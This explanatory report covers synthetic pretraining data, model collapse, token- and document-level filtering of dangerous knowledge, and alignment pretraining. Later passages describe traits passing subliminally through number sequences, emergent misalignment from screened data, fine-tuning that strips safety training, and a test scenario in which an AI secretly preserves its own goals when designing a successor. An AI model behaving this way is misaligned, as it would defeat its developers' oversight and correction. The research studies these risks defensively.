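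In *It's All Training*, the team expanded each seed passage using smaller generators fine-tuned on examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One generator, based on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, wrote 100 questions about each passage. Prompting a single large model with different instructions had produced too little variety, so a program drew a value on each of six axes for every question.

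| Axis | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type of question | Finding information, solving a problem, analysing, comparing, predicting, combining information |
| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex |
| User | Expert, professional, informal reader |
| Result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) |
| Language | English for about 80% of the corpus, otherwise mostly other European languages |
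| Style (in a newer part of the corpus) | Direct, indirect, oral |

These axes are factors of variation in the sense used for designed data. The program draws each value independently, so it does not guarantee that every passage gets every pair of values. A comparing question with an absurd premise, for example, has a probability of 1/6 × 5%, or 1 in 120. The chance that 100 questions about a passage include at least one is

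$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{120}\right)^{100} \approx 57\%.$$

Across the whole corpus, however, such pairs appear many times.

The result axis is deliberately uneven. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer every question confidently.

A second generator receives the question, the seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a short reasoning trace in a compact notation that marks claims as certain or uncertain, then writes an answer. The related passage lets the text connect facts that do not appear together in the seed.

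SYNTH also includes multiple-choice questions, editing and translation tasks, creative writing, and answers that cite retrieved passages. For arithmetic, a program puts new numbers into about 3,000 templates and recalculates the solutions. Because the pretraining data already includes these tasks, the models need no separate training to follow instructions.

### How SYNTH compares with web-derived text

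The team trained a model with about 600 million parameters on 158 billion tokens of SYNTH, roughly two passes through the dataset. It trained two more models with the same design and number of training steps, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF files from the web. These two models could not give valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the team trained them further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions.

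| Pretraining text | Multiple choice, 22 tests (%) | Open questions, 8 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | 41.8 | 22.0 |
| Wikipedia, about 17 passes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs, about 1.2 passes | 25.1 | 13.5 |

SYNTH led by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. On multiple choice, however, both other models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they had far less practice with that format than the SYNTH model. *It's All Training* argues that format cannot be the only cause, because SYNTH still led after the others had extra training. The lead on open questions supports this. The comparison does not include a corpus such as DCLM, though, and 17 passes over Wikipedia is a weak alternative to SYNTH.

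Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite ranking with a version of SYNTH released in 2025. Training on it gave a score of 10.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. Their training runs were much shorter, and their tests gave each model three worked examples and did not use SYNTH's chat format. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but SYNTH's advantage depends on how one tests it.

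Comparing the models at an equal number of training steps also leaves out the compute used to generate the corpus. Including its share of that compute, which was divided among the four models trained on SYNTH, the 600-million-parameter model took 2,379 GPU-hours, compared with about 945 and 1,019 for the other two models in the comparison. These figures exclude the calls to Gemini. The gap would shrink if more developers reused the corpus.

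Removing the reasoning traces barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions or recall of facts. It lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 42.6% to 33.5%, and the score on questions about nuclear engineering from 45.0% to 35.0%. It raised the score on one test of answering from conflicting information by 3.9 points. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

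The SYNTH model's main weakness is broad knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on about 36 trillion tokens, beat it by 4.7 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 on open questions. The SYNTH model did particularly badly on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and on a geography test. The team attributes this to the limited number of seeds.

The team showed the limit more directly by asking a larger SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters and about 1 billion active, about the subjects of Wikipedia articles and checking the claims in its answers. OLMoE is a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters.

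| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer | Checkable claims that were right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Among the seeds | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH | Not among the seeds | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | Among SYNTH's seeds | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Not among SYNTH's seeds | 7% | 81% |

The SYNTH model often declined to answer when it lacked the information, as its designers intended, but it made many mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Training on varied questions about one set of articles did not teach it facts from other articles.

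### Format, emphasis and new information

A generator can write only from its sources, its own parameters and random choices. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for the source documents, G for the generator and S for the synthetic text. Information theory then gives

$$I(W;\, D, S) \le I(W;\, D, G),$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Adding synthetic text to the sources cannot reveal more about the world than the sources and the generator already contain. If the generator only rephrases its sources faithfully, it adds no facts at all.

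This limit applies to a learner that can use everything in its training text, and language models fall far short of that. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rewording the same biographies added no new facts, but it made the existing ones usable by the model. New phrasings can therefore make up for a lack of varied wording in a corpus.

Some of the benefit of model-written text comes from its format. Niklaus and colleagues found that turning web pages into tables with a question raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM, while the score on HellaSwag fell from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn that a corpus can score well by resembling the benchmarks without being better in general. But when Datology AI raised the share of natural conversational text from under 4% to 50%, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, so a conversational style alone explains little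 of the benefit.

A generator can also help by leaving out adverts and repetition, so that facts make up more of the training tokens. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewriting web documents as Wikipedia articles shortened them from an average of 1,243 tokens to 708, partly because of a 1,024-token limit. Datology AI found that plain summaries raised accuracy from 45.5% to 46.7%, almost as much as Cosmopedia's textbooks, which raised it to 47.1%. Much of the benefit of textbooks may therefore come from condensing information that is already on the web.

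There is some evidence that generators also pass on their own knowledge. Yu and Xiong used a 30-billion-parameter generator to write questions and answers about web pages. The resulting text did better than RePro's on world knowledge but worse overall, and they suspect that much of its benefit came from knowledge already in the generator. However, larger generators mostly do not produce much better training text, which suggests that this is not the main benefit of rephrasing.

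Developers need new sources to add facts reliably. For telecommunications, the SYNTH team used technical standards and Wikipedia articles, expanding about 93 million tokens into 460 million. Further training on this text raised their 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%.

In the recipe corpus from the start, if the web has no recipe for a low-salt Ethiopian stew made in a pressure cooker, faithfully rephrasing existing recipes will not produce one, but a generator asked for that combination can write a plausible recipe from what it has learned about Ethiopian food, salt and pressure cookers. This fills the gap in the grid, though only a cook or another reliable source can establish whether the quantities and cooking time are right.

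## How training on model-written data goes wrong

One slightly wrong model-written recipe does little harm in a large corpus, but errors and omissions can build up as models train on the output of earlier models. This happens when web crawls collect generated text, and when developers use one generation of models to write training data for the next. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse.

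### How copying a copy loses variety

The effect appears even in a model with only two parameters, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (a bell curve). The first round estimates both from n samples of the original distribution, which are the only real data used. Each later round estimates them again from n new samples drawn from the previous round's estimated curve.

The estimated variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean x̄. The samples lie closer to x̄, on average, than to the true mean μ:

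$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar{x}-\mu)^2.$$

The first term on the right averages σ², the true variance, and the second averages σ²/n. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, and after k rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples per round, an average of 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high pull up the average.

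Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The average variance across runs then stays constant, but a typical run still loses about 64% of its variance in 100 rounds, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.75. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that even with the correction, the variance goes to zero within a number of rounds roughly proportional to n.

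Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about 3 times as rare. Values more than two away become 48 times as rare, and values more than three away about 3,800 times as rare.

Suppose each round draws as many words as the original corpus contained, using the word frequencies from the round before. A word that happens not to be drawn gets a frequency of zero and can never return. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds if it appeared once in the original corpus, and an 82% chance if it appeared ten times. A word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive. Sampling alone therefore takes a very long time to erase anything common, but a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first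 round.

### Collapse in a language model

Neural networks also make errors that don't depend on the number of samples, because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution or training may fail to find the best parameters. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes how all of these errors can compound. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

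They tested this with OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each 64-token passage in the dataset and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

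When the later models received no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. In one example without the original text, the ninth generation answered a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Over the generations, more of the text consisted of passages that the first model rated as highly probable, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But the later models also produced more passages that the first model would almost never have written, so they were adding errors of their own. Penalising repetition made the results worse, so repeated phrases were not the cause.

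The experiment used a very small model and a harsh procedure. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably made the text less varied faster than random sampling would have. The team also discarded all the human-written text after one round, which few developers would do.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made that last objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They showed that the error stays bounded if each round's synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

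Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves a version of this for linear regression. In each round, the current model labels T new examples with d inputs each, random noise of variance σ² is added to the labels, and a new model is fitted. If each batch replaces the last, the expected error after k rounds is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

If all batches are kept, it is

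$$\sigma^2 d\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j\,(jT-d-1)}.$$

The table gives the results for 10 inputs, 100 examples per round and a noise variance of 1.

| Rounds | Error when each batch replaces the last | Error when all batches are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 11.24 | 0.18 |

By round 10, the newest batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, and by round 100 it is a hundredth, so its random errors barely shift the fit. Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that keeping every dataset will remain practical as models and datasets grow.

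A bounded error still disappoints a developer who keeps adding data, because the model never gets better. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, examine the case where some new real data arrives in every round, as it does on the web. Their model is again a normal distribution. The training data includes all earlier samples, and nobody can tell the real ones from the synthetic ones.

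They prove that any fixed share of real data above zero, however small, eventually brings the error down to zero. The speed depends on α, the synthetic share of each new batch. With N samples in total, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to

$$N^{-1} \ \text{ if } \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad N^{-2(1-\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When synthetic samples are in the minority, halving the error takes about twice as much data, the same as with only real samples. When 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much, which is unattainable in practice. An estimate from a pool of a million samples that is 90% synthetic is only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples alone, even though the pool contains 100,000 real samples.

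Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they added only synthetic images, quality never rose above its first-round level, but it did not get steadily worse. When each batch included some real images, quality improved, but more slowly when fewer of the images were real. When the share of synthetic images was high, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory does not predict.

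### A constant share of flawed data

*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), also led by Dohmatob, is much more pessimistic. It finds that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. According to Kang and colleagues, the paper reports this effect with as little as 1% synthetic data when training a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show where such a limit comes from. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. In their set-up, real labels follow a rule with parameters w<sub>real</sub>, and synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule with parameters w<sub>syn</sub>. If a share p of the data is synthetic and the two kinds are shuffled together, training heads for a compromise:

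$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,w_{\text{real}} + p\,w_{\text{syn}}.$$

The compromise differs from the true rule by p times the difference between the true and synthetic rules, where p is the synthetic fraction of the data. Since the loss is the squared error, the remaining excess error is p² times that of the synthetic rule, which is 1% with 10% synthetic data and 25% with 50%. Adding more data in the same proportions does not reduce it.

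Training on all the synthetic data first and on the real data afterwards removes the limit, because the real data gradually corrects the error. Good synthetic data can also help by giving the second stage a better starting point. Li and Zou derive an exact condition for when this order beats training on the real data alone.

Turgeman and Tirer prove that any constant share of real data is eventually enough, while *Strong Model Collapse* and Li and Zou find that any constant share of synthetic data sets a limit. These results are compatible because they involve different generators. Turgeman and Tirer's generator is the model itself, refitted every round, so its errors shrink as real data accumulates. In the other two papers, the generator never improves, and its errors are all in the same direction.

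| Set-up | Earlier data | New real data | Generator | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, normal distribution | Discarded | None | Refitted every round | Variance falls to zero |
| Ott, regression with all batches kept | Kept | None | Refitted every round | Bounded |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | A constant share | Refitted every round | Falls to zero, very slowly if most data is synthetic |
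| Li and Zou, shuffled | One round only | A constant share | Fixed and slightly wrong | Stops at a limit |
| Li and Zou, synthetic data first | One round only | All of it in the second stage | Fixed and slightly wrong | Falls to zero |

Li and Zou's set-up is closer to a developer buying a large batch of text from one generator, while Turgeman and Tirer's is closer to the web as a whole, where both the models and the human-written text keep changing.

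These theories also assume that the real data is exactly what the model should learn to reproduce, which is not true of a raw web crawl. Kang and colleagues found that mixtures of rephrased and web text beat web text alone, and they conclude that the predictions of strong collapse do not carry over to rephrased text. They regard their poorer results with textbook-style text as largely consistent with collapse theory. They did not test a second round of generating text and training on it.

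### Several claims under one name

According to Ott, a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues found at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training procedures.

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. When a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, using the corrected variance, the variance goes to zero, which is collapse by one common definition. Another definition requires the distance from the original distribution to grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the average distance does so, but Ott proves that the distance in any single run settles at a finite value and that a few extreme runs account for the growing average. Ott also shows that the variance does not go to zero if the number of samples per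 round grows fast enough, even when each round discards the old data.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much higher than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By this standard, Ott's regression with all batches kept can count as collapse, because a hundred batches of real data would have given an error far below 0.18.

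Repeated copying can also make data more orderly. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a theoretical model in which successive generations of networks, each trained on data from the last, settle on a stable and well-structured dataset. This is encouraging for research on how languages acquire regular grammar, but less so for a developer who wants to preserve irregular facts, because a dataset can become more regular by losing its exceptions.

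### What checking the samples changes

In all the theories above, every synthetic sample goes into the training set. If a developer keeps only the samples that pass a check, the check can add information that the generator lacks, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested data selection on ImageNet by repeatedly retraining a classifier on its own labels. Accuracy fell from round to round when the classifier trained on all of these labels, but held steady when it trained only on difficult examples whose labels passed a check. The check came from a pretrained model and was imperfect, so selection does not have to be flawless to prevent collapse.

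How much a check achieves depends on how often the generator is right. If a share c of the samples is correct, and the checker accepts a share a of the correct samples and a share b of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted samples that are correct is

$$\frac{ca}{ca+(1-c)b}.$$

In figures that Dohmatob and colleagues collected, the language model Qwen2.5-32B solved 16.5% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition but only 1.0% of the hardest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted solutions to the full set of problems would be correct, but only 8% of the accepted solutions to the hardest problems would be. To raise that 8% to 64%, the checker would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of wrong solutions.

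For mathematics and code, a program can often check samples that strictly. But a checker cannot supply a solution that the generator never produced, and it can narrow the data. If it rejects unusual but correct samples more often than ordinary ones, rare cases disappear faster than they would without it.

### Why filling gaps is the hardest use

The case for synthetic data is strongest for subjects people have written little about, but generators are least reliable on those subjects. The larger SYNTH model made more mistakes on subjects outside its seed articles, and even Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall facts it had stored from little-viewed Wikipedia pages.

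Errors about rare subjects are also harder to catch. A wrong baking time for banana bread conflicts with thousands of other recipes, so a developer can find it by comparing them. If the corpus has only one recipe for a low-salt Ethiopian stew made in a pressure cooker, the developer has nothing to compare it with. Checking the recipe with another language model may not help much, because that model probably trained on the same web pages and lacks the same information.

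Asking a model for more samples does not guarantee more variety, as Qwen 3's uniform mathematical problems showed. Switching to another model may not help either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Kang and colleagues counted words to compare the variety of synthetic and web pretraining text. Their synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. Common Crawl's word frequencies were also the closest to those of the test sets, but training on Common Crawl alone did not give the lowest loss. Some narrowing of vocabulary therefore seems acceptable when the text is clearer and the mixture still contains plenty of web text.

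The easiest failure to miss is false coverage, where many samples carry the label for a combination of attributes but have nearly the same content. A designer could ask a model for 1,000 recipes for low-salt Ethiopian stews and get one lentil stew recipe worded 1,000 ways. The count of filled combinations would rise, but a model trained on these recipes would still learn little about how such stews differ.

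*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) measured a similar effect with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes, shoes and bags. In each round, a new image generator trained on a small pool of fresh real images and images from the previous generator, some of which the team had altered with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

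The noise pushed some images of other items just far enough to count as bags, and it moved typical bags away from the centre of their category. These effects partly cancelled out in the total, so a developer who only counted labels would have noticed neither. The team therefore recommends measuring the core of a rare category separately from the whole category.

They also developed a way to forecast the loss without running all six rounds, by combining the results of separate single rounds. Its predictions of the risk of losing at least half of the core were off by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points for nine of ten simple generators, and by 16 for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round. The experiments used only 128 training examples per round, far fewer than a real corpus would contain.

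### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting synthetic data may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. Undesirable behaviour also passed through number sequences, even after the team filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

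The explanation lies in the parameters the two models share. Suppose that training the first model, the teacher, changed its parameters by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. The second model, the student, starts from the same original parameters and takes one small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If J describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to each parameter and η is the step size, then the student's own change Δ<sub>S</sub> is approximately η J<sup>T</sup>J Δ<sub>T</sub>, and

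$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta \, \|J \Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on numbers can also pick up its animal preferences, because both depend on the same parameters.

This reasoning fails if the two models start from different parameters, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The effect is therefore less of a concern when pretraining a model from scratch on another model's text than when further training an existing model on text from a closely related one. A developer can reduce the risk by generating the text with a model from a different family.

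Training on model-written data can also go wrong in ways that do not obviously depend on shared parameters. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that such data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening the documents therefore does not remove the need to test the model trained on them.

### Model-written text on the web

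A developer who never generates training text will still collect some model-written text from the web. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). The detector classified about half of the articles published since late 2024 as mainly AI-written. Ahrefs, a search marketing software company, examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 for *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025). About three quarters contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% seemed to be entirely AI-written.

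These estimates differ because they count different things, and both depend on detectors that make mistakes. They also describe new pages, whereas a pretraining corpus includes many years of older ones. Filtering also changes the share of model-written text, and may raise it, because quality classifiers tend to favour the tidy, explanatory style that language models write in.

There is little sign so far that model-written text in web crawls has damaged pretraining. While building FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues counted phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as a large language model", in successive Common Crawl snapshots. The phrases became much more common from 2023 onwards, but models trained on the newest snapshots did not do clearly worse than those trained on older ones. This is weak evidence, because the snapshots differed in many other ways and losing rare facts would barely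 change a model's average score.

People also check generated text by choosing which of it to publish and often correcting it first, although someone who publishes thousands of pages to attract advertising may not check any of them. In Turgeman and Tirer's idealised model, the value of being able to remove synthetic samples grows without limit once they make up more than half of the new data. Generated text may already make up that share of new web articles.

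Removing model-written text is difficult, because detectors make mistakes and edited text mixes human and machine writing. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging a corpus without labels. Shumailov and colleagues expect an advantage for developers who collected their data before language models became popular. Common Crawl's older snapshots are public, so anyone can still obtain web pages from that time, but those pages contain nothing about later events.

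## How the corpus affects a model's behaviour and dangerous knowledge

Developers can leave text out of a corpus to keep a model from learning something dangerous, or add text to influence how it behaves. Most safety training happens in post-training, after the model has learned from its corpus. Post-training can teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon, but anyone who can download the model's parameters can usually undo this with a little further training. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject first.

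### Removing text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second, a small classifier judges from the whole text of each flagged document whether to remove it. Fewer than 10% of documents reach the classifier, so the filter needed less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, or about 8% of the pretraining documents.

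The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team presented the options separately and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, such as HellaSwag and the parts of MMLU outside biology.

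The effect was also hard to reverse. The team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models still resisted learning the dangerous knowledge far better than models protected only by post-training. Earlier protections typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

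O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

They also tried adding false information about the removed subjects, which a language model wrote by altering real papers. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false text may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

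### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to discard a whole page to remove one sentence. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from quotations in English pages, so a developer who wanted a model without any French would lose a lot of English too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters single tokens instead. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models know too little about real dangers for the method to be tested on them. They aimed to make the models bad at medicine without making them worse at biology.

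Their classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computing one. They then tried two treatments of the medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read these tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared their loss on medical articles with that of models trained on everything. The measure was

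$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used with filtering}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both figures grew with model size, whereas filtering for quality may lose its value as compute grows. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. But the test results also suggest that token filtering was effective. After it, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

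Classifier errors weaken the method considerably. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its decisions at random raises the error to

$$0.11 \times 0.9 + 0.89 \times 0.1 = 18.8\%,$$

and when the error rate was low, even small increases made filtering much less effective.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, 5 billion of them medical. A cautious filter that removes 80% of the medical tokens and 2% of the others leaves 1 billion medical tokens and 93 billion others. An aggressive filter that removes 99% of the medical tokens and 30% of the others leaves 50 million medical tokens and 66.5 billion others. Compared with the cautious filter, it leaves one-twentieth as much medical text but more than two-thirds as much other text, from which a large enough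 model can still learn general skills. In tests with up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off as models grew, although it lowered general performance at every size.

The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts, which makes this plausible.

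### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use information that a user or a search tool gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented correct answers here, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

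O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user could have found the text with the same search tool. This argument is more convincing for looking up a fact than for a task that requires combining many papers. The limit can even be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it could give approved researchers a version connected to a database of the missing material and give everyone else a version without the database.

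### Why some toxic text can help

The benefit of removing toxic text is less clear. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering it out made models write less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether a developer should keep some toxic text and suppress toxic output afterwards.

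Researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that the posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's representation, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

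$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as the team added examples of it.

If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal language, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal language. If adding toxic examples to the pretraining data reduces the overlap to 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. Adding toxic text should therefore make toxicity easier to remove without damaging other abilities.

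The team tested this with steering, which shifts the activity of 30 of the model's attention heads away from toxicity as it generates text. They also tried a written instruction, fine-tuning on examples, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Software rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text indicates how much each method reduces the model's general ability.

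| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

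The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss rose much less. The benefit was small when the correction was fine-tuning on examples, and strong steering seriously damaged general ability. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and rose above that share. The best share for a larger model could be quite different.

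The result also depends on the steering staying in place. Anyone who downloads the parameters can leave it out and get the more toxic model.

This seems to conflict with the success of filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be abusive requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without many examples, and a model may need to recognise abuse to avoid it.

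Filtering out knowledge does not necessarily make a model harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on data filtered by token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They think the model only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. It was bad at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so the effect also depends on the filtering method.

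### Adding documents about AI systems

Web pages also contain a lot of fiction and argument about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on these pages might learn to predict that an AI assistant will act that way, and then act that way itself when it plays the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the same kind of corpus as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

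The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. One action is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers and users intend. In one situation, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly protect the current system's goals. For 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. The documents, written as news reports, papers and stories, explained why the AI chose one action over the other. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

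| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

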